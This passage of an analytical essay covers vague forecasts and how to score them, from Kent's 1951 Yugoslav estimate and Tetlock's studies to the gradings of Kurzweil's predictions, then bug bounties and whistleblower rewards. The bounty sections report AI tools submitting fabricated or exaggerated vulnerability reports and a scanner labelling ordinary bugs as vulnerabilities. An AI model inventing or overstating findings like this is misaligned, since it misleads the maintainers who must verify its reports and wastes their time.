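Nobody could score the Yugoslav estimate afterwards the way they could score the economists' numbers. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft and a committee of the agencies had reviewed it, yet the board members hadn't noticed that they disagreed. This is a problem for any reward for vindicated dissent, which requires a recorded consensus to depart from. The member who put the odds of invasion at 20% and the member who put them at 80% had approved the same sentence, so if an invasion had come, nobody could have told from the estimate which of them had dissented.

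The phrase also hid changes of opinion. A follow-up estimate in May, *NIE-29/1* (1951), reported that the Soviet satellite states had become more able to attack with little warning and were still preparing militarily. It said these developments gave "added emphasis" to the March conclusion, and repeated the words "serious possibility". A reader couldn't tell whether the odds had risen from 30% to 35% or from 30% to 60%.

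### Right whatever happens

No invasion came in 1951, and the analysts could say that they had called it only a possibility. They could also have defended the estimate if there had been an invasion, by pointing out that they had called the possibility serious.

The Brier score measures the advantage of this freedom. Suppose the authors can wait for the outcome and then choose any number in the board's range. They can say they meant 20% after a quiet year or 80% after an invasion, and score 0.04 either way. Someone who has to name a number beforehand can guarantee no better than 0.25, by saying 50%, because any other number risks a worse score. Under a vindication reward, the authors can claim the reward for their phrase if there is a war, and point to its low reading to avoid any penalty if there isn't.

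Kent didn't think his colleagues were cheating, but he writes that analysts facing a difficult estimate look, "consciously or subconsciously", for an expression that seems definite yet frees them from responsibility. His examples include "serious possibility", "apparently", "suggests" and "reportedly". The officials they write for make this worse. If analysts say that something is impossible to estimate, officials ask what the analysts are paid for, or threaten to go to people who know less. The analysts then sometimes answer that a situation will probably continue, but only if several other things happen, and give no odds for those conditions.

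Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that tied five phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of between 5 and 12 points. They reserved "possible", without an adjective, for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Even with the margins, the chart had gaps, and no phrase covers a 15% chance, for example. Some colleagues laughed at the chart and others argued against it. Kent soon gave up hope of printing it in the back of every estimate, so it reached few readers. Photo interpreters meanwhile went on using "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable".

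Even a numerical estimate needs a rule for how close is close enough. The CIA article *On the Accuracy* asks how far above 500 a true figure would have to be before an estimate of 500 "should forthrightly be deemed wrong". It also treats "possible" as expressing no judgement of probability, so using the word alone is an honest way to admit ignorance, as long as nobody later claims credit for it.

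### What experts said after a miss

Kent wanted analysts to give odds so that readers would understand their judgments. Odds also make forecasts possible to score, which is why the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for them. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a study that ran from the 1980s to 2003. Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected about 82,000 probabilities from them. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert divided 100% among them.

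On average, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave each outcome a one in three chance, and they did worse than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. The experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. The better forecasters tended to draw on many ideas and qualify their conclusions, while the worse ones applied one big theory to everything, which is easier to put into a headline. The study can't show whether journalists pick confident people or fame makes people confident. Either way, fame was no sign of accuracy, just as a famous correct forecast was a poor guide to the accuracy of the economists Denrell and Fang studied.

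Experts who had confidently predicted something that didn't happen seldom concluded that they had misunderstood the situation. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, mentions two standard defences, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Tetlock's book adds several others, including that an outside event upset an otherwise sound prediction. All three can be reasonable, but each replaces the original claim with one that is easier to satisfy.

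In 1995, Quebec voted against independence by little more than one percentage point. An expert who had predicted that Canada would break up could fairly say that it almost happened, and the close result does count against anyone who had put the chance at 1%. But that defense changes the claim from "Quebec will leave" to "Quebec will leave or come close to leaving". An expert who believed this argument would also mark down their own narrow successes as near failures.

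Forecasters who say "I was only wrong about the timing" are removing the deadline after the fact, which turns a risky claim into a safe one. Suppose a government has a 5% chance of falling in any given year. The chance that it falls is about 23% within five years and 64% within 20 years, and it approaches 100% with no deadline.

The excuse that "something unexpected got in the way" changes "the government will fall" to "the government will fall unless something unexpected happens". A forecaster can make a proper conditional claim by naming the condition in advance, such as a 70% chance that the government falls if oil stays below $50. If oil goes above $50, nobody scores the claim, whether or not the government falls. But a forecaster who decides afterwards which events were unexpected sets aside only the misses.

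Together, the three excuses can explain away the failures in almost any forecasting record. Imagine 100 predictions like the one about the government, each with a 23% chance of coming true within five years. About 23 come true and 77 fail. If three in ten of the failures were close, the forecaster can count 23 of them as almost right, which leaves 54. If the forecaster can blame outside events for half of those, 27 remain, and the forecaster can say that these haven't happened yet. The forecaster can then claim 46 successes and no failures, although only 23 predictions came true.

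The experts' excuses didn't affect their scores in Tetlock's study, because they had given probabilities with deadlines. The excuses only protected their confidence in their theories. A pundit who has never given a number or a date can't be scored, so excuses can determine how the public remembers the prediction. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) calls such predictions "vague verbiage" and recommends contests in which everyone has to state numerical probabilities.

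### Whether the numbers mean anything

One of Kent's colleagues told him that his chart gave language "a bogus precision". Many people still find it pretentious to say there is a 35% chance of a war. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe a deeper doubt, going back to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, that it may be impossible to assign a probability to a unique event. The year 1951 happened only once, so no one can work out the chance that Yugoslavia would be invaded that year by counting how often it was.

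Nobody can check a single forecast of 35%, but thousands of forecasts can be used to test whether such precision improves accuracy. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) did this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a large tournament on world politics. They rounded the forecasts so that every number within the range of a phrase such as "likely" became a single value. The sets of phrases they tried included the ones intelligence analysts are now supposed to use. If the difference between 60% and 68% were arbitrary, this rounding would do no harm and might even help by removing noise. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the loss didn't depend on very extreme forecasts, short time horizons or one particular scoring rule.

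The size of the loss depends on how coarse the phrases are. Take an idealized forecaster whose probabilities are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With exact numbers, this forecaster expects an average Brier score of 1/6, or about 0.167. Dividing the scale into $n$ equal bands and replacing every forecast with the middle of its band adds

$$\frac{1}{12n^2}.$$

| Number of phrases | Added to the Brier score | Increase |
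|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0017 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 12.5% |

So using seven well-defined phrases worsens this forecaster's score very little on average, while using only "likely" and "unlikely" worsens it quite a lot. The losses are larger than average near the ends of the scale. Someone who correctly believes in a 1% risk and has to report it as Kent's "almost certainly not", at 7%, expects a score about 36% worse. The rounded number would also lead a company that should act only on risks above 3% to act when it shouldn't.

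These figures are calculated as if everyone agreed on what the phrases mean. The Yugoslav estimate lost far more information, because its readers and authors attached different numbers to the same words. The tournament result also has limited relevance to pundits, because the forecasters were answering questions with clear answers and deadlines. It provides little evidence about whether anyone could put a useful number on a phrase like "serious instability".

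Some evidence suggests that numbers can do harm, though not quite the harm Kent's colleague had in mind. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* describes survey experiments with national security professionals. Reading numerical probabilities didn't make them falsely confident; they became more cautious about risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at the task. This is a good reason to train forecasters and keep score, but a weaker reason to go back to words, which would make the overconfidence harder to detect.

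Vague words have also caused harmful confusion. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the plan had a "fair" chance of success. General David Gray, whose team had assessed the plan, had meant odds of about three to one against. According to a footnote in Friedman and colleagues, Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

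### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

In the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted what technology and society would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. Most pundits never publish anything so easy to check. Kurzweil later graded his whole list for 2009, so he can't have built his reputation on that list by hiding the misses. People have since argued about how to interpret the predictions.

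Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He graded 115 (78%) as correct, 12 (8%) as "essentially correct", 17 (12%) as partly correct and 3 (2%) as wrong. Admirers usually repeat the combined figure for the first two groups, which is 127, or 86%. Even the number of predictions in the book depends on who is counting and when. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, an earlier count by Kurzweil covered 108 predictions, of which he graded 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94% together.

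Kurzweil's grade of "essentially correct" mostly excuses bad timing. He gives it to predictions that he still expected to come true within a year or a few years. One was the precise claim that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When Kurzweil wrote his review in 2010, the fastest machine in the world was still nearly eight times too slow, and IBM expected to start running one that was fast enough in 2012. When a technology improves exponentially, a prediction that is off by three years can also be off by a factor of eight in speed.

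Kurzweil's defence is that his critics said he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years. He gives the example of a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under detailed rules the two men negotiated, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine must be taken for human in conversation. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor will have won if a computer first passes in 2033, but says his own vision of the future will still have been essentially correct.

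A scoring rule can give credit for dissent that is nearly right. Suppose Kurzweil predicts an event for 2029, the consensus is 2100, and it happens in 2033. Kurzweil would be off by four years and the consensus by 67, so a reward based on the size of the error would give him most of the credit. But the forecaster and the judge have to agree on that rule before the event and apply it to every prediction. Otherwise the forecaster will ask for a strict reading of the date when the prediction is right and a generous one when it is wrong.

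The wording of other predictions left much more room. One was that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes by 2009 and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings" and other ornaments. A critic had marked it false, and Kurzweil graded it correct. They could disagree because of three expressions:

- **"Personal computers"** could mean the machines that people called personal computers, or any device with a processor that serves one person. Kurzweil includes music players, phones and hearing aids.
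- **"Embedded in"** could mean built into a garment or carried in it. Kurzweil counts devices in shirt pockets and mentions a jacket with many hidden pockets for gadgets.
- **"Commonly"** could mean that most people have one, that nobody is surprised to see one or merely that shops sell them. Kurzweil points out that he didn't say all computers would be like this.

A music player in a jacket pocket makes the prediction true only if we read both "personal computers" and "embedded in" loosely. Kurzweil also has better examples, such as running shoes with a microprocessor in the sole, but he did not specify how many people would have to own them. He could have written in 1999 that by the end of 2009 at least one American adult in ten would own a garment or piece of jewellery with a built-in processor, which a survey could have settled.

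He was just as generous in grading the prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers "on and around their bodies". He called it essentially correct after counting the printer on a person's desk and noting that new chips contain several processors each.

### What other graders found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did a small initial check in *Kurzweil's predictions*. He divided the 2009 chapter into 63 paragraphs and graded ten chosen at random. He judged five at least weakly true and four at least weakly false, and he couldn't classify the other. Readers graded the same ten in the comments. One gave Kurzweil four out of ten and thought that was generous, and another gave him between 10% and 20%.

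Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, then organized a larger exercise, splitting the predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers worked through them in random order and made 531 assessments. They marked 42% of these true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering website, marked 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false, but its result is less reliable because its members chose which statements to grade.

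Armstrong tried to remove the benefit of vague wording without rewriting the predictions. He told graders to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. They had to decide for themselves what words like "many" and "routinely" meant, and then give no benefit of the doubt. As a warning, he gave the invented prophecy "Two mighty towers will fall", which looks accurate after September 2001 but would have been useless beforehand because it could equally have described the decline of two institutions. Armstrong did allow two extra years, up to 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had probably forced many predictions into a ten-year format.

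For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong recruited more volunteers, and 34 of them made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were to read ambiguous wording intuitively. About 24% of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true" and 65% were "false" or "weakly false", with plain "false" making up half of the total. Longer forecasts gave Kurzweil's technological trends more time to go wrong, and his virtual reality predictions did especially badly.

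The programmer Dan Luu gave the harshest verdict in *Futurist predictions*, which graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia that an admirer had cited as support for the 86% figure. Luu found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. Including a few that Luu considered too doubtful to grade raises this to 7 of 62, or 11%. The list covers several of Kurzweil's books and includes predictions for 2019, so Luu wasn't regrading the same 147 predictions.

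| Grading | What it covered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | 59 predictions for various dates | 7% | 93% |

("Right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false". Kurzweil's partly correct predictions and the volunteers' undecided assessments are in neither column. Luu's wrong column is everything on the list of 59 that Luu didn't accept as correct.)

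Luu objects to Armstrong's totals for 2019 because they count individual votes, not how many predictions came true. When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction and rounded to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 predictions came out as "true" and 32 as "false". But this method makes it hard for a disputed prediction to count as true. If three-quarters of graders say "true" and a quarter say "weakly false", the average rounds to "weakly true". So 3 out of 105 is closer to the share of predictions that nearly every grader accepted than to an accuracy rate.

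Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly safe, so they don't excuse his low hit rate as bold ones would. For example, Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019, but their use was already growing steadily when he made the prediction. Such predictions shouldn't be rewarded as vindicated dissent, since hardly anyone disagreed with them. Luu also accuses futurists in general of what amounts to deliberate vagueness and betting on contrarian long shots. A futurist who is right 4% of the time can make 500 predictions and advertise 20 hits.

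### How much was wording and how much was the grader

The gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the nine volunteers' 42% is about 44 percentage points. The volunteers' grades allow a rough estimate of how much of it unclear wording could explain. They marked 27% of their assessments true, 15% weakly true, 11% undecided, 14% weakly false and 32% false. If every grade short of a plain "false" reflected wording that left room for interpretation, and Kurzweil deserved the benefit of the doubt each time, his score would rise to about 68%. On this basis, unclear wording can explain at most about 25 points of the gap. The remaining 19 or so come from claims that Kurzweil accepted and the volunteers thought were plainly false.

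This division probably understates the effect of wording. A grader who takes "personal computer" in its ordinary sense may confidently mark a claim false without noticing that the term has another sense. The two lists also divide the book differently, and the volunteers allowed two extra years. Nobody has measured the effect directly by giving the same graders a vague and a precise version of each prediction. One reader of Armstrong's first post suggested a related test, in which some graders would see a prediction and others would see its opposite. If 60% of the first group agreed that a technology was ubiquitous and 60% of the second agreed that it wasn't, the wording would account for much of the result.

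The effect of the grader is easier to see here, because several people graded the same words. One of the ten predictions in Armstrong's first check was that cables would be disappearing and that computer components would communicate wirelessly. Armstrong looked around an office full of cables, considered the rise of wireless devices and called the prediction weakly true. One reader called it false because wired mice, printers and displays were still more common. A second went through the five types of component Kurzweil had listed and thought he was clearly right only about microphones, which a third reader disputed. They were looking at much the same world but disagreed about whether "disappearing" means becoming less common or nearly gone, and about how much of a prediction has to be right.

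Much of the difference between lenient and strict graders comes from how they answer that last question. The reader who gave Kurzweil 10% to 20% required every part of a prediction to be basically right, while Armstrong accepted a prediction if most of it was right. Luu was strict too, and rejected a prediction about computers the size of "rings, pins, credit cards and books" because only book-sized computers had arrived. If a prediction has four independent parts and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 41%. Over many such predictions, graders who agree on every fact would report about 80% if they scored each part separately and about 41% if they scored each prediction as a whole.

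Some outside graders also made mistakes. The strict reader nearly marked one prediction false before Armstrong's link showed that the technology existed. Errors like this could lower Kurzweil's scores, since people are more likely to overlook a new product than to imagine one. But they would have to be very common to account for a 44-point gap, and Kurzweil's own errors would tend to raise the scores he gave himself. Armstrong noticed that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour, but says there is no way to tell whether this was deliberate, hindsight bias, or a sign that Kurzweil had meant something different from what he wrote.

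A prediction's wording determines which verdicts a reasonable grader can choose from. In the 2019 exercise, all the volunteers agreed on only five statements, all predictions about virtual reality and simulated touch that had plainly failed. They disagreed most about the claim that computation is "everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer is "rarely an issue". Precise words didn't always produce agreement, though. The second most disputed statement was that electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks and similar machinery. Armstrong thought this was false, but some volunteers apparently treated "fully" as "mostly".

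### A precise claim with a 30% chance

Forecasters can express honest uncertainty without being vague, by defining an event and saying how likely it is. "There is a 30% chance that Soviet or satellite troops will cross the Yugoslav border before the end of 1951" expresses a lot of doubt, but it specifies what would count as an attack and by when. "Yugoslavia will face serious trouble" sounds more confident but is far less informative, because it is strategically vague about which event is being predicted.

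With a single forecast of 30%, the forecaster can partly defend either outcome, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But the forecaster still gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the attack comes and 0.09 if it doesn't, and can't change the score afterwards. The defence gets weaker over many forecasts. If someone gives a 30% chance to each of 50 unrelated events, about 15 should happen, give or take three or so. If 25 happen, the forecaster was probably wrong about the odds.

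The simplest way to tell honest uncertainty from deliberate vagueness is to ask, as the Policy Planning chairman did, what odds the person had in mind. Kent had an answer ready, so his uncertainty was honest even though the sentence he had approved was useless. Someone who relies on vagueness will answer with another vague phrase or say that the question misses the point. The question has to come before the outcome is known, because afterwards anyone can supply a suitable number.

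Kent saw why people with honest doubts avoid plain words. A 30% chance of something terrible is very important, but a reader who sees "improbable" will probably stop worrying about it, so analysts write "serious possibility" to keep the reader's attention. Kent advised using a few more words and stating the chance. In March 1951 that would have forced an argument, because the board member thinking of 20% and the one thinking of 80% couldn't both have signed the same figure.

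## Bounties that pay only for confirmed reports

A report of a security flaw in a program is much easier to check than a forecast of "serious instability". It points to a piece of code and describes how an attacker could misuse it, and people who know the program can usually tell whether it is right. Many companies and software projects offer outsiders payments, called bug bounties, for such reports. Reporters are paid if reviewers confirm the flaw and usually lose nothing if they don't.

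Few everyday arrangements come closer to a pure vindication reward than a bug bounty that pays only for confirmed reports. The developers released the software because they thought it was safe enough to use, and the reporter disagrees. Nobody records the developers' belief as a probability, but otherwise the break-even formula applies directly, with the bounty as $R$ and $c$ close to zero.

A pundit's audience can wait for events to settle a prediction, but reviewers have to check a bug report to find out whether it is right, and any report they skip might describe a real vulnerability. A long-shot report therefore takes very little effort to submit and a lot to review.

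### curl's bounty from 2019 to 2026

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying bounties through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on the results ever since.

Stenberg (2020), in *curl's bug bounty one year in*, counted 112 reports in the first year, well before chatbots could write a convincing one. Only 6 of them, or about 5%, described real security problems. For reports after the first year, the rate was higher, at about 18%. After five and a half years, the project had received 477 reports in total and confirmed 73 (15%) as vulnerabilities. Another 92 (19%) described ordinary bugs with no security risk, and 311 (65%) weren't bugs at all.

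In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg put the average award at $1,220. A low-severity flaw earned roughly $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000. He wasn't surprised that these awards attracted "luck-seekers". He didn't mind them much, because the team could usually dismiss a bad report in a few minutes. He worried more about long, well-written reports that were wrong, which took much longer to disprove.

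In 2025 AI made those reports easy to produce. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about a fifth of the year's reports were "AI slop", such as confident accounts of flaws that didn't exist. About two reports arrived each week, and by early July only 5% of the year's reports had proved genuine. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for between half an hour and three hours per person.

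That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If one report in 20 is genuine, the team works 30 to 240 hours for each genuine one. At the earlier rate of 15%, the range is 10 to 80 hours. Quick dismissals reduce these totals, but several reviewers were volunteering a few hours a week.

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. It had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, and in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) still considered it quite successful. But the confirmation rate had dropped from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. In a notice reproduced in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

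Stenberg had been less sure of this six months earlier. He wrote then that many of the people sending slop seemed to believe they were helping, and that taking the money away might therefore not stop them.

### More reports, and better ones, without the money

On the day it stopped paying, curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Reports became less frequent. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, said it was too early to know why, and that some slop had already reached the new, unpaid inbox. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without paying for reports.

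By late April the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. According to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, 15 to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, and many more of the remaining reports described real bugs than before.

| Period | Payment | Platform | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, from April 2019 | Yes | HackerOne | 112 | 5% |
| First five and a half years | Yes | HackerOne | 477 | 15% |
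| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About two a week | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer than before | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Payment, platform and the quality of AI tools all changed within a few months, so it is hard to tell whether curl drove guessers away by removing the reward for guessing. When someone on social media asked Stenberg why the reports had suddenly improved, he replied, posting as bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

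The number of reports fell when curl stopped paying bounties and left HackerOne at the same time. It rose to a record after curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying. So the lack of money didn't keep people away for long, and the low number in February may have had more to do with people not knowing where to send their reports.

Figures from HackerOne also suggest that payment wasn't the only cause of the surge in reports in 2025. Stenberg says the number of reports to curl rose sharply over the year before the bounty closed, while the numbers for other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Rails and Node.js, barely changed or fell slightly. He still suspected that money was a big part of the explanation, but couldn't say why curl was affected more than the others.

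In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that the quality of their reports was improving too. These projects were all receiving reports written with the same new tools, but they are unlikely to have all dropped a bounty that winter.

Ending the payments may still have helped, perhaps by driving away the worst reporters in February, just before better tools brought in a new group. Measuring the effect of money would require comparing similar projects that kept paying with ones that stopped, over the same months. Nobody seems to have done this.

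The team's workload grew even though the hit rate recovered. At two reports a week and a 5% confirmation rate, curl received about 1.9 unconfirmed reports a week in 2025. At twice the volume and a rate of 15.5%, that rises to about 3.4, almost 80% more, and each report took longer to assess because it was more plausible. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by May more than one report was arriving every day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and he was spending nearly all his time on them.

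The team took all of July off from security reports. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) reports that they enjoyed it enormously and that no emergency occurred. He expected a backlog when they reopened, and the other security teams he belongs to had seen no real slowdown.

After dropping its bounty, curl was on course by late May to publish 30 vulnerabilities before the middle of the year, compared with 87 in almost seven years of paying bounties. The number of confirmed flaws shows no drop to suggest that skilled researchers stopped looking, as some had feared. Better tools could be making up for researchers who left, though, so this doesn't prove that the bounty was useless.

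### Real bugs with the wrong label

Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives a detailed example of good AI reports. OSS-Scanner is a service from the AI company Anthropic that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. After signing up, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November 2026. Each came with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem.

The maintainers initially judged that 41 of the 45 described something that needed fixing, but they accepted only 5 (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 (80%) as "just bugs". Of the other four, three weren't bugs and one had the issue backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the security hole it warned about. Among ordinary reports earlier in the year, about 43% had been "just bugs".

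So the scanner found a real problem 91% of the time, but the problem was a vulnerability, as it had claimed, only 11% of the time. It would rate very highly if judged on finding problems, but below the average reporter if judged on finding vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

Reporters can interpret the line between a bug and a vulnerability generously, as Kurzweil did with "personal computers". AI tools try unusual combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens. The result is a security flaw only if a real application would use that combination, and the reporter can always say that one might. Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

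A bounty that pays ten times as much for a high-severity flaw as for a low one gives people a reason to exaggerate. But curl paid nothing for these 45 claims, and the scanner's output was still exaggerated. People can also want recognition more than money. In February 2026, after the bounty had ended, one reporter appealed to an outside body because curl refused to list an issue in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Stenberg didn't know why the reporter cared so much.

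An Anthropic researcher using OSS-Scanner, the tool that produced the over-labelled reports, also found a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg called it one of the worst in curl for a long time. As with the 3% warnings discussed earlier, a source with a low hit rate can still be useful, but someone has to check its reports.

### Google pauses a bounty that was still paying

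Google's bounty for its own open-source software opened in August 2022 and covers projects such as the programming language Go. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) lists rewards of $100 to $31,337, so the top prize was over six times what curl paid for a high-severity flaw.

In March 2026 Google began to demand better proof in bug reports. Many AI-written reports had either invented a way to trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). From 1 October the programme stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the software itself, although it still took reports about the supply chain, the process by which code is built and distributed. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic,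 *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). It promised an update in early 2027.

Google, which kept paying, offers only a limited comparison with curl because it hasn't published a confirmation rate. It was overwhelmed by invalid reports, whereas curl found that its slop had practically gone by the spring after it stopped paying. But about 85% of curl's reports in spring 2026 weren't vulnerabilities either, so Stenberg could also have called the vast majority of them "not valid" if he had counted ordinary bugs that way. Google complained in March about bugs with little security impact, which suggests that some of its invalid reports were of this kind.

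Google doesn't seem to think that bounties in general have failed. It paid out a record $17.1 million across its programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). It has asked researchers for short reports with a working reproducer. It also suggested that people shut out of the open-source bounty try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to the code rather than reports of flaws.

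### Whistleblower tips to the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people who report financial wrongdoing. If a tip leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower gets between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards of more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025, or about $1.25 million each on average.

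Prizes of that size make extremely long shots worthwhile. Suppose writing a tip takes an effort worth $10 and a successful one earns $1.25 million. The effort is lost whether or not the tip succeeds, so a tip is worth sending if its chance of success is better than

$$\frac{10}{1{,}250{,}000} = 0.0008\%,$$

or one in 125,000.

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, or 44%, an average of about 33 a day between them. The same two had sent over 14,000 the year before.

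This looks like lottery-ticket contrarianism, but the SEC doesn't say what the two people wanted or how good their tips were. They might have been hoping for an award, pursuing a grievance, or reporting what they sincerely took to be fraud. Someone who sends 33 tips a day because they see fraud everywhere isn't responding to the reward, and removing it wouldn't stop them. Still, the figures show that very few people can fill a channel when sending another claim takes almost no effort.

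The SEC's penalty for abuse applies to award claims, which come after tips. When the SEC announces a successful case, people who think their tips contributed to it must apply for an award. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. Sending thousands of useless tips isn't grounds for a bar under this rule, and the SEC doesn't say whether the two prolific tipsters were among the five.

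Applications for awards can also be long-shot bets. Because the SEC publishes a list of the cases that qualify, people can apply for a share of the award in one case after another. The first two people the SEC barred from applying had each filed hundreds of applications unrelated to the cases, and had ignored repeated warnings to stop (SEC, 2021).

### Bars and reputation scores

A bar takes away future rewards, so it deters people in proportion to what they expect to earn. It is a serious threat to an employee with good evidence of fraud but hardly any threat to someone who files hundreds of hopeless applications, which may be why warnings had so little effect. The bar still saves reviewers from having to assess that person's claims.

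Penalizing bad reports works only if the reporter can't come back under another name. On HackerOne, a reporter's reputation falls when a project rejects a report as not applicable. Stenberg considers this a mild threat to experienced users and pointless against new ones, who can open another account the following week. If new accounts are free, bans have the same weakness, and so do caps on reports per account, such as X's limits on AI writers of Community Notes.

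Node.js, which runs programs written in JavaScript, tried to shut out reporters with a poor record. The project usually received six or seven reports a month, but over 30 arrived between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, according to Briefly's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum of 1.0 for "Signal", HackerOne's name for a reporter's average reputation per report. The average includes unconfirmed reports as well as confirmed ones.

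A minimum average works like a minimum hit rate. Suppose that a valid report earns 7 points and an invalid one loses 5. A reporter whose reports are valid with probability $p$ then averages

$$7p - 5(1-p) = 12p - 5,$$

which reaches 1.0 when half the reports are valid. A scattershot reporter can't get there by sending more reports. But neither can a careful researcher who investigates difficult, unlikely flaws and is right one time in five.

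Newcomers are the hardest group to deal with. Node.js at first let people without a score send a limited number of reports. Anyone could get around the limit by opening new accounts, and the project ended this allowance on 19 February 2026. New researchers now have to contact the security team through a chat service. A strict rule could also keep out valid reports. By autumn 2024, curl had paid 27 people for 69 reports, so 27 of those reports, or 39%, were someone's first paid report to curl. Some of the 27 people may have had a good record elsewhere, but a rule that admits only people with a record would have turned away the others.

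Node.js' experience also gives little evidence that the threshold or the loss of money solved the problem. Its bounty stopped when the outside fund that paid for it was suspended, but the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project, still described a surge of near-identical reports from AI tools, most of them about real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities.

### What a deposit would deter

The most direct way to raise $c$ is to charge for wrong reports. Code4rena's *Bounties* describes such a scheme on a platform where people look for flaws in cryptocurrency software. Each report requires a deposit of 25 USDC, a digital currency meant to be worth $1 a unit. The reporter gets the deposit back if the report is valid, or if the project accepts the problem but decides not to fix it, and loses it if the report is invalid or spam. Sherlock, a similar platform, also keeps the deposit if the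 flaw was already public.

Suppose curl had charged $25 in this way while it was paying an average of $1,220 for a confirmed vulnerability. Ignoring the value of the reporter's time, a report would be worth sending if its chance of success was above

$$\frac{25}{1220+25} \approx 2\%.$$

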